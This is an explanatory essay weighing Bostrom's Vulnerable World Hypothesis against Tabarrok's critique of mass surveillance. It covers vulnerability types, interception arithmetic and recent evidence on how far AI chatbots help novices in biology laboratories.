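# Would mass surveillance do more harm than good even if a civilization-destroying technology were known to be coming?

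## What is the dispute about?

Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population, not just of people the authorities already suspect. Governments usually defend it as a tool against terrorism and serious crime, and opponents usually object that it threatens privacy and free speech and could be abused. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. He concluded that a civilization could have general protection against such inventions only if it watched nearly everybody in real time, but he left open whether that protection would be worth the drawbacks.

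In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok thinks that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good even if people knew that a civilization-destroying technology was coming. A panopticon here means continuous real-time monitoring of everyone, combined with the power to intervene before an act is complete.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck because he sees no sign of especially careful technology policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues,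 somebody will eventually draw it.

To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

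In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he has to tell them why, and each explanation spreads the secret further. Suppose he wins over Albert Einstein and then President Roosevelt, much as he did in reality, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. Universities shut their physics departments. The dismissed physicists speculate about the reason, some guess correctly, and eventually one of them talks. Scientists abroad also make the same discovery on their own.

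The government can then try to remove the ingredients, but no civilization can give up metal, and broken glass and hidden batteries would remain available for years. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and curious people destroy many cities, people flee the others, and the authorities stay in power through paid informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

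Bostrom argues that in a large enough population, somebody will have a motive for almost any act, whether hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what happens. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. A few hundred of them acting separately, each destroying one city, would be enough to destroy civilization. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess for which he offers no data, but he notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

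### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more careful wording, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, and he gives it three features:

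- **Weak preventive policing.** Preventive policing means stopping a crime before anyone carries it out, as opposed to punishing it afterwards. States do it imperfectly. They cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to commit a serious crime, even one that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Weak global governance.** States have no reliable mechanism for solving problems that require them all to cooperate, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
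- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest (money, power, status, comfort), and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. For comparison, the two World Wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the threshold far below human extinction because he wants to know when the consequences of leaving things as they are become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He expects that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction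 of whole regions.

The hypothesis describes what happens if policing and global governance stay weak, so someone can believe it without believing that civilization is doomed. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," by Nick Bostrom, distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and the argument over surveillance is mainly about Type-1. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that civilizational devastation is extremely likely under the "semi-anarchic default condition," in which preventive policing and global governance are weak and people's motives vary widely. The danger comes from the "apocalyptic residual," the people who would act to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom's main example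 is "easy nukes," a thought experiment in which nuclear weapons are easy to make.

### The High-tech Panopticon

In the late eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a circular prison in which an inspector at the centre could look into every cell, but the prisoners could not tell whether he was looking. Bentham called it the "panopticon", from the Greek for "all-seeing". Bostrom borrows the word for his "High-tech Panopticon", the following short sketch of what very intensive surveillance might involve.

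1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software interprets them in real time. It classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
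3. When the software flags something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex with staff on duty around the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer decides what to do. He or she may speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a rapid-response police unit or a drone.
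5. If the wearer still refuses to stop after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest or the authorities may impose some other penalty.

To protect the people being watched, software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors also monitor the freedom officers closely for abuse.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used. He also treats the details as replaceable. For example, smart glasses could replace the necklace, and the public could do some of the review. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass the full version of the clip to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it deserved a closer look. In a partial version of the system, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened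 concern" would wear the tags. He thinks the full system may soon be affordable, at less than 1 percent of world GDP if the yearly cost per person falls to around US$140.

This surveillance differs from what states already conduct in two ways. It covers everyone all the time, including people nobody has grounds to suspect, and it is meant to stop an act in progress. Camera footage that helps detectives after a bombing would not be enough, because a sufficiently large attack may leave no functioning state to investigate it.

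### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Halting technological development would be so harmful that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Secrecy fails for the same reasons that Szilard fails. Controls on materials work when the materials are rare, but are little use when they are as common as glass and batteries. Deterrence does not work on people who do not mind being caught.

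One might instead try to shrink the apocalyptic residual, for example through better mental health care or less extremism. Bostrom estimates that halving it would lower the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If an invention lets an average person kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed for devastation is therefore just as uncertain, and halving the supply of attackers only helps if the number needed lies between the old supply and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spreads evenly over four orders of magnitude, halving the supply prevents devastation in about 7.5 percent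 of cases. If the technology is so destructive that a single attacker is enough, only a residual of zero would be safe.

The remaining option is interception, which would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Some states might refuse, so Bostrom adds global governance strong enough to make them comply. He thinks the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

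Bostrom draws a narrower conclusion from this than his reputation suggests. He writes that protection against a wide range of black balls is "a considerable reason" in favour of such capacities, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 percent chance should therefore give the reason about a tenth of the weight it would have if the hypothesis were certain. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it counts in favour of something but other reasons may outweigh it. Bostrom expressly declines to say whether they do in this case.

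He also says that he will write "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, because they are already well known, and warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the objections are weak. He does mention a few briefly. Despotic regimes could protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who think that everything they do is on record might become guarded and conventional. A pernicious ideology that captured a world government might never again permit an alternative. He sets some ordinary benefits against these harms, such as less crime, milder punishments and more trust between strangers.

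The reason is also limited in scope. It supports a capacity to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large supermajority condemns, and it supports wider powers only if they help create that capacity. Bostrom suggests that "structured transparency", a design under which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, might keep the power narrow, but he leaves open whether this is achievable in practice. This matters because a tag that can detect someone assembling a weapon can also be used to detect who attends a meeting.

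### What Tabarrok claims

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* was an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes threats to humanity's survival very seriously. Tabarrok defends political liberty and fast technological progress against the thought that such threats make both too dangerous. He put his thesis most exactly in an exchange with a reader about the essay, and it has two parts:

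- A panopticon would *probably* do more harm than good, even for a civilization that knew a black ball was on its way.
- It would *certainly* do so if nobody came up with new ways of aligning and constraining state power.

The claim that mass surveillance would certainly do more harm than good is false if there is even one credible scenario in which existing institutions, despite their faults, run a panopticon well enough to avert a larger disaster. The claim that it would probably do more harm than good could still be true. Assessing that claim requires weighing how often things would go well against how often they would go badly, and how bad the results would be.

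Tabarrok supposes that the black ball is coming, which is the most favourable premise for an advocate of surveillance. If a panopticon would do more harm than good even then, the case for building one on a mere suspicion is weaker still. But even if a panopticon would do more good than harm when the danger is certain, it might still do more harm than good when the chance of danger is one in a hundred.

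Tabarrok strengthens the claim further by leaving out most of what people ordinarily dislike about surveillance. He intends it to hold even if all that matters is preventing existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He does this partly because he expected people who worry about existential risk to dismiss an appeal to liberty for its own sake. They often regard the possible future as so valuable that no present loss of freedom could weigh much against it. So he argues on their terms that a global surveillance state would itself threaten mass killing and permanent stagnation, and would have motives to develop dangerous weapons of its own. A weaker argument would be enough for readers who also value privacy.

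Bostrom and Tabarrok have different scales of disaster in mind, though neither dwells on the difference. Bostrom sets his threshold at the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the economic equivalent, whereas Tabarrok speaks mainly of existential risk. A disaster on Bostrom's scale from which the survivors recover is a different loss from a tyranny that never ends, and mass surveillance could conceivably make the first less likely and the second more likely.

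### Did Bostrom recommend it?

Several readers complained that Tabarrok had attacked a position that Bostrom only analyses. They mainly cited a sentence in Tabarrok's essay saying that, on Bostrom's view, even a small chance that the hypothesis is true requires surveilling and controlling everyone on earth. One reader replied that Bostrom makes no such claim. Bostrom's passage about states that fail to install surveillance concerns a special case, a biological black ball that could kill billions in a single malicious use.

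The text supports the reader's interpretation on this point. A reason whose strength is proportional to a probability is weak when that probability is small. Bostrom's passage on delinquent states also calls for surveillance machinery "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use, and Tabarrok left those words out when he quoted the passage.

Tabarrok admitted to some loose wording and noted that his essay elsewhere describes the argument as *pro tanto*. But he held to his larger point, citing the policy summary on the paper's first page. There Bostrom writes that civilization "would need" a system of "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that suddenly put mass destruction within everyone's reach, and that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the invention arrives. Tabarrok argued that,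 since his essay assumes such inventions are there to be discovered, Bostrom advocates this policy for the case under discussion.

That reads too much into the sentence, though the reading isn't absurd. Bostrom is stating what a particular goal requires, and in the next item of the same summary he describes narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as background checks for laboratory staff and a small number of closely monitored DNA suppliers. At the end of the paper he suggests that anyone trying to stabilize civilization might prudently begin with such partial measures. But he also tells readers with influence over policing and global governance that fundamental changes in those areas "may be the only way" to achieve general stability. Other critics have objected that many readers will take a paper with a policy summary, in a journal called *Global Policy*, as advice whatever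 caveats it contains.

It is fair to say that he does not recommend a panopticon but thinks nothing less would protect civilization against Type-1 vulnerabilities in general. Tabarrok denies this too, arguing that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Cheap vaccines or good protective equipment might also defeat an engineered plague, and a state that could stop the plague might not want to. The reader answered that a plague that vaccines could defeat in time would not be a black ball, because a black ball devastates civilization by default. Tabarrok replied that the need for surveillance then follows trivially from the definition. Both have a point, but the definition cannot settle whether any real technology would satisfy it, or whether anyone could recognize such a technology before it was too late.

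### The comparison to make

Whether mass surveillance would do more harm than good depends on what it is compared with, and it is easy to choose a baseline that decides the answer in advance. Almost any system of mass surveillance looks good compared with a world where the technology arrives and nobody does anything, since that world is assumed to be devastated, but almost any looks dreadful compared with a peaceful world where the technology doesn't exist.

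The useful comparison is between two worlds that face the same coming technology. In one, states build a system of mass surveillance. In the other, they put the same money, talent and political will into the best available response without it, which might combine protective technology such as vaccines and air disinfection, targeted monitoring of particular materials and laboratories, and delays to the most dangerous research. In both worlds, the attacks that a response fails to stop count against it. The case against surveillance also includes the burden it places on billions of harmless people, whatever its rulers do with it later, and any disaster it makes more likely. Surveillance is the better choice only if the extra destruction it prevents, compared with the alternative, is greater than the harm it adds.

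## What would we have to know about the coming technology?

Tabarrok grants that people know a civilization-destroying technology is coming, but this could mean four different things. They might know only that such a technology exists, or they might know which technology it is, when it will arrive, or who will be able to use it. A government could easily know one of these without the others, and each affects the case for surveillance differently.

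If a government knows only that a black ball exists, it cannot guard the ingredients, screen the specialists or prepare a vaccine, because it doesn't know what the weapon is. Watching everybody is one of the few precautions that might still help, which favours a universal system over a targeted one. But the system would also work badly, because nobody could tell the software which activities are suspicious. Bostrom says interception depends on how long the attacker needs, how visible the steps are and whether an observer can tell them apart from innocent behaviour, all of which vary with the technology.

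Knowing which technology is coming makes surveillance more effective, but it also helps the alternatives. Engineers can start work on a defence, and if the ingredients are rare, states can guard those instead of monitoring the whole population. If the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, the case for watching people gets stronger.

We may well gain these two kinds of knowledge together. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. But a little oxygen and a strong spark would ignite the sand, and the heat would release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, spreading the fire across the planet. The idea would seem absurd to people who did not know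 the chemistry, and learning it would enable them to start the fire.

On such a planet, people could hardly learn that the danger exists without learning how to cause it. Nielsen adds that a hint can be enough. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. Another physicist read the interview and worked out the design. A government that wanted public support for a panopticon would face Szilard's dilemma, because explaining the panopticon's purpose might spread the idea of the weapon.

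### The four types of vulnerability

It also matters what kind of black ball is coming, because Bostrom's four types call for different remedies.

A Type-0 vulnerability, in Bostrom's terms, is a hidden risk that leads to devastation by accident. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts to convert ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but calculations can contain mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute. Advance knowledge would prevent almost all Type-0 disasters. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if well-coordinated people would have gone ahead in the mistaken belief that the benefits outweighed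 the costs, so if they knew of the danger, they would cancel the experiment.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines and nobody could detect a missile launch in time. Whichever superpower struck first would escape mostly unharmed, or might believe it would, and each would fear that the other was about to strike. Cameras around the necks of Soviet and American citizens would not have helped. *Who shapes global risk* makes a similar point about the present, noting that the writer's neighbours have no influence on whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could just as easily make such dangers worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript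 and persuade their own people.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they have an incentive to, and the harm adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases cause 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. Governments would need to agree on limits and enforce them, but they would not need to catch every polluter in the act, because the gases take time to build up, courts can punish offenders afterwards, and it does not matter if a few get away. Bostrom sees a larger role for surveillance in some stranger cases, such as a mob that grows by killing everyone who refuses to join it.

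Type-1 is the only type that calls chiefly for watching individuals, because one person or a small group can do the damage, the threat of punishment doesn't deter them, and a handful of failures to stop them may be enough for disaster. The more destructive the weapon, the harder it can be to make and still count as Type-1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive, and he doubts that this would count. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, it would count, and he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

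Knowing that a black ball is coming therefore supports mass surveillance only to the extent that the ball is likely to be Type-1. Bostrom does not estimate how likely Type-1 is compared with the other types. Someone who thought all four types equally likely would have to give the argument only about a quarter of its full weight, even before counting the harms of surveillance.

### What "by default" assumes

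The reader who challenged Tabarrok took the definition of Type-1 to mean that masks and vaccines have already failed, so that something like mass surveillance must follow. Tabarrok complained that this makes the conclusion trivial.

The reader infers too much from the words "by default". The three features of Bostrom's default condition concern policing, global governance and human motives, not medicine or engineering. If devastation is extremely likely under that condition, then the protection that people would ordinarily develop and pay for is not enough. But the best protection they could develop, if they knew what was coming and spent accordingly, might still be enough.

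Suppose governments could vaccinate everyone against a pathogen within a month, but only if they had built the factories beforehand. Governments don't ordinarily build such factories, so a release would kill a fifth of humanity before the vaccine was ready. This would be a Type-1 vulnerability by Bostrom's definition, and building the factories would remove it without any surveillance. Bostrom says the period of vulnerability can end without better policing if some technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. But he allows that no such technology may be possible for some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, and in those cases the reader's conclusion is close to right.

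But if the definition allows for protection, Tabarrok's complaint fails too. The need for surveillance then follows from Bostrom's further argument that the alternatives would not work, not from the definition, and that argument could be right about one technology and wrong about another. Tabarrok also relies on a convenient definition of his own. He claims that people are safe if they discover a dangerous technology and its antidote at the same time. A second reader objected that discovering an antidote is different from having it in use everywhere. Tabarrok replied that the antidote to a virus costing $5 per infection might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents, and that his claim holds if "antidote" means something cheap and powerful enough to counter the black ball when both appear together. This makes his claim true by definition, but it does not show that any given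 black ball has such an antidote.

### Who would use it?

We would have to know how many people would want to use the technology and how many of those would be able to. Bostrom's guess that the apocalyptic residual contains more than 8,000 people covers only the first number. If only one person in 10,000 had the necessary skills, and the residual were no more skilled than anyone else, we would expect fewer than one of those 8,000 people to be able to act.

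Bostrom's argument that halving the residual (the number of willing attackers) would do little to lower the risk depends on not knowing what the weapon is. With a known technology, the halving could matter very little or a great deal. Going from 8,000 attackers to 4,000 would hardly help if one release of a pathogen is enough, but it could prevent devastation that takes 5,000 separate bombs.

A surveillance system that catches half of all attackers has the same effect as halving their number, so on Bostrom's assumptions it would also lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If the uncertainty covers four orders of magnitude, a system that catches nine in ten attackers would prevent devastation in about a quarter of cases. His argument therefore works only if surveillance stops almost every attacker.

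Some people certainly want mass death. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, argue that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. Bostrom reasons from large numbers in the same way, but a handful is far fewer than his 8,000, and both figures are guesses. Either number would be too many if one person could use the weapon to kill billions, but a handful of attackers would not devastate civilization with a weapon that destroys one city at a time.

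Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ideologies that could lead a group to the same decision. Some groups believe that a corrupt world has to perish before a better one can begin. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. A strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, could imply that painlessly ending all life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted this last ideology.

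Aum Shinrikyo belongs to the first kind. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the sect had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The sect even sought a weapon that could cause earthquakes. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambition of such groups has vastly exceeded their capability. This offers only limited reassurance here, because a black ball would by definition give them the capability they lack.

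They are somewhat reassured that threatening humanity is currently much harder for one person than for a group, whose members usually have to share the motive. Few ideologies could unite a group around killing everybody. There would be less reason for reassurance if the technology let one person do what now takes a team.

The size of the residual also depends on what the weapon does, and Bostrom's estimate does not account for this. Far more people would destroy an enemy city than would kill everyone, including the people they claim to fight for. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons does not show that it would have released a plague as likely to kill Muslims as anyone else. Fewer attackers are needed when a weapon is more destructive, but fewer people would probably be willing to use it, unless they expected to survive. The environmental group RISE, for example, wanted to kill off humanity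 and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Harsh policing might also increase the number of people who want revenge.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has catalogued people who might want to destroy the world, explains why motives matter in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016). Torres compares a world where nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of doomsday weapon with one where a quarter of the population can use a single kind. If everyone in the first world is peaceful and some people in the second are murderous, the first is the better place to live, even though more of its people have access to such weapons. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres recommends also asking who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had happened. The answer may be people who did not want one,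 such as a reckless government or company, and a system designed to catch misfits with homemade weapons could miss them.

Some people doubt that small groups are becoming more dangerous. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post about Bostrom's paper, that he had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend, whether for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But Sandberg also found that a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

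This is good evidence against a steady rise in the damage that small groups can do, but weaker evidence against a sudden jump like the one Bostrom's easy bomb would cause. If Hanson is right about the past, we might get little or no warning before a Type-1 technology appeared.

### How much warning would there be?

Bostrom argues for acting early because the warning may be shorter than the time needed to build a panopticon. He thinks a system like the one he describes would take many years, in addition to the time needed to win political support. But a leading laboratory might publish a paper, and a week later a blogger might post a clever way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction. States would then have only days or hours to impose intense control. They might have no time at all if people denied the danger, or if governments could not explain it without spreading the knowledge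 needed to cause the destruction. He concludes that the machinery might have to exist beforehand, perhaps as a standby system that states leave largely unused until an emergency.

However, this differs from the situation Tabarrok supposes. In Bostrom's story, nobody knows about the technology until it arrives, so whoever built the panopticon must have acted on a general suspicion. If people learn of the technology only a few days in advance, they don't have time to build anything. If they know twenty years in advance, they can build the panopticon in time, but they can also use that time to develop a defence. Mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism made of mirror-image molecules, is an example of a danger that biologists warned about long before anyone could create it.

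The case for mass surveillance is strongest when the warning is long enough to build a worldwide surveillance system but too short to build a good defence. If the system took ten years to build and an adequate defence took fifteen, twelve years' warning would favour surveillance, but twenty might not. There may be no such length of warning for a given technology, because a defence might be just as quick to build, and nobody can find out without knowing what the technology is.

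A dangerous technology may also take several years to go from discovery to easy use. Bostrom expects that some black balls would at first require special equipment and training, so perhaps only biologists in a particular type of laboratory could use them. During those years, screening job applicants to these laboratories more closely could make a real difference. A government that knew who the first users would be could focus on them first, and prepare for when everybody else could use the technology too.

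A long warning helps little if people don't act on it. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them. They and other countries nevertheless spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom uses this history to argue that we can't count on states to cooperate after a warning. But worldwide surveillance would itself require states to cooperate, unless one could impose it on the rest. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support extreme measures after a few cities had been destroyed, but he fears that without such clear evidence the will to act might never appear.

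### How close is AI-assisted biology?

Engineered pathogens are the nearest real candidate for a Type-1 technology. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biological weapons the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use on their own to threaten humanity directly, because organisms reproduce and contagious ones spread without further help. Making them also requires less skill than it used to. In 2017 a small biotechnology company, Tonix, synthesized the horsepox virus, which is harmless to humans but related to smallpox. Student teams in an annual competition now do work that only experienced laboratory staff could do several years ago.

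Experts disagree about how far this will go. Some point to persistent technical obstacles and to our poor understanding of how genes act together. Others think most of the obstacles will eventually disappear. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge that the likelihood of terrorism causing existential harm in the near to medium term is "extremely low." But by existential harm they mean extinction or a global collapse of civilization, and killing 15 percent of humanity would be easier.

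Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might remove much of the remaining need for skill. They outperform experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but these scores do not show that they can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of this in a physical laboratory, the largest public trial of its kind. The models brought no significant improvement on the main measure. The researchers registered the trial in advance, fixed their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group, and had the results judged independently. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

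This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anybody into a bioweapons maker in 2025, but it is weak evidence about later models. Researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). A mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right pieces and method. So a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing experiments, was not the only reason the novices failed. Better advice may still not be enough for a novice to succeed, and only another trial with current models could show whether it is.

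A second group from SecureBio, with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, thinks that people take too much comfort from the need for tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. That may be true, but the simplest route need not lead to anything like civilizational devastation. In 2025, for example, Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look up how to make the poison ricin. The police suspected that they planned to use kitchen utensils, and it's unclear whether the chatbots helped. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would have come nowhere near devastating civilization.

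The more immediate danger seems to come from people who already have training. Anthropic reported in September 2026 five cases in which researchers had tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by *The Guardian*. In one case, the researchers planned to give a highly pathogenic bird flu virus mutations that could help it spread among mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so even someone who read the whole conversation might not be able to tell whether the project was legitimate. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise rather than replacing it.

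AI is meanwhile giving experts new abilities. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to help compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria, not people. A fairly small AI model can do such work if it has the right biological data, so many people would have enough computing power for it. There is no public evidence that an AI system has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

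On this evidence, AI-assisted biology is not yet a Type-1 technology. Its current state looks more like the early period Bostrom describes, when the people able to do the most harm are few, trained and mostly attached to laboratories, and screening them could help a good deal. The argument for watching everyone depends on how quickly that group grows, and the best public measurement of what novices can do with AI used models that are already out of date.

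## Would universal surveillance stop the attack?

Bostrom thinks universal surveillance could often stop the attack. He finds it plausible that a state using today's technology to the fullest could already protect itself against "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities, and he expects better technology to extend the protection. He does not estimate how many attackers such a state would miss, although for some weapons, whether surveillance prevents catastrophe depends almost entirely on that number.

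Four things have to go right for a panopticon to stop an attack:

- The attacker prepares in a place that the sensors cover, and does something that they can record.
- The software, and then a human reviewer, recognise the preparation for what it is.
- Somebody intervenes before the attacker finishes.
- All of this works wherever attackers live.

Small failure rates add up. If each of the first three steps works 99 percent of the time, the system stops about 97 percent of the attackers in the places it covers. If 1 percent of attackers live in places it doesn't cover, perhaps because a state has refused to join, the system can't stop more than 99 percent of all attackers, however well it works elsewhere.

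### Time, visibility and innocent explanations

To judge whether an attack could be intercepted, Bostrom asks how long it takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look innocent. The answers are nearly opposite for a homemade bomb and a homemade pathogen.

Someone with glass, metal and a battery at home might need only a few minutes to assemble Bostrom's easy bomb. A camera could film this clearly, and software given the design could probably recognise it, since few people would have an innocent reason to arrange those objects in exactly that way. But if assembly takes five minutes and the nearest officer is ten minutes away, the officer will arrive too late. The authorities could try to intervene earlier, when the attacker collects the materials, but millions of people handle glass, metal and batteries every day.

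A pathogen might take weeks or months to make, which gives the police plenty of time. But many of the steps resemble ordinary research, and the only difference between a vaccine researcher and an attacker may be what they intend to do with the result. Surveillance might reveal that intention through messages or searches. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could watch what people type and what appears on their screens. But a careful attacker could avoid writing anything down. A Type-1 technology makes lone individuals newly dangerous, and universal surveillance would probably work less well against them than against groups, whose members have to communicate.

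An attacker could also cover or break the tag. The system could treat every silent tag as an alarm, but honest people's tags would break too. If each tag failed on one day in a thousand, eight million tags would go silent every day, and somebody would have to check on all the wearers quickly enough to stop an attack.

### How many attackers can the system miss?

Suppose that *N* people each try once to carry out an attack, and that the system stops each of them with probability *s*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is *s*ᴺ. The following results use Bostrom's guess of about 8,000 willing attackers and assume that all of them are able to try.

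| Share of attackers stopped | Expected successful attacks | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |

If one release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, only the last column matters. A system that stops 999 in 1,000 attackers would almost certainly fail. To have even a 50 percent chance of stopping them all, it could miss no more than about one in 11,500. The danger would also last for as long as people could use the weapon. If there were 8,000 new attempts every year, a system that stopped 99.999 percent of them would have only a 45 percent chance of getting through a decade without a successful attack.

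Surveillance could save civilization from the easy bomb with much less reliability, because each bomb destroys only one city. Suppose it would take 300 destroyed cities to devastate civilization. A system that stopped 99 percent of 8,000 attackers would let through about 80, and almost certainly fewer than 300. Even one that stopped 97 percent would probably keep the number below 300. Losing 80 cities would be one of the worst disasters in history, but if each had a million inhabitants, the dead would make up about 1 percent of humanity, compared with Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent.

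The number of attackers matters just as much. If only ten people in the world were willing and able to release the pathogen, a system that stopped 99 percent of attackers would have about a 90 percent chance of stopping them all. Surveillance might also reduce the number who try. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people in the apocalyptic residual, but some of them might not attempt a plan they expected to fail.

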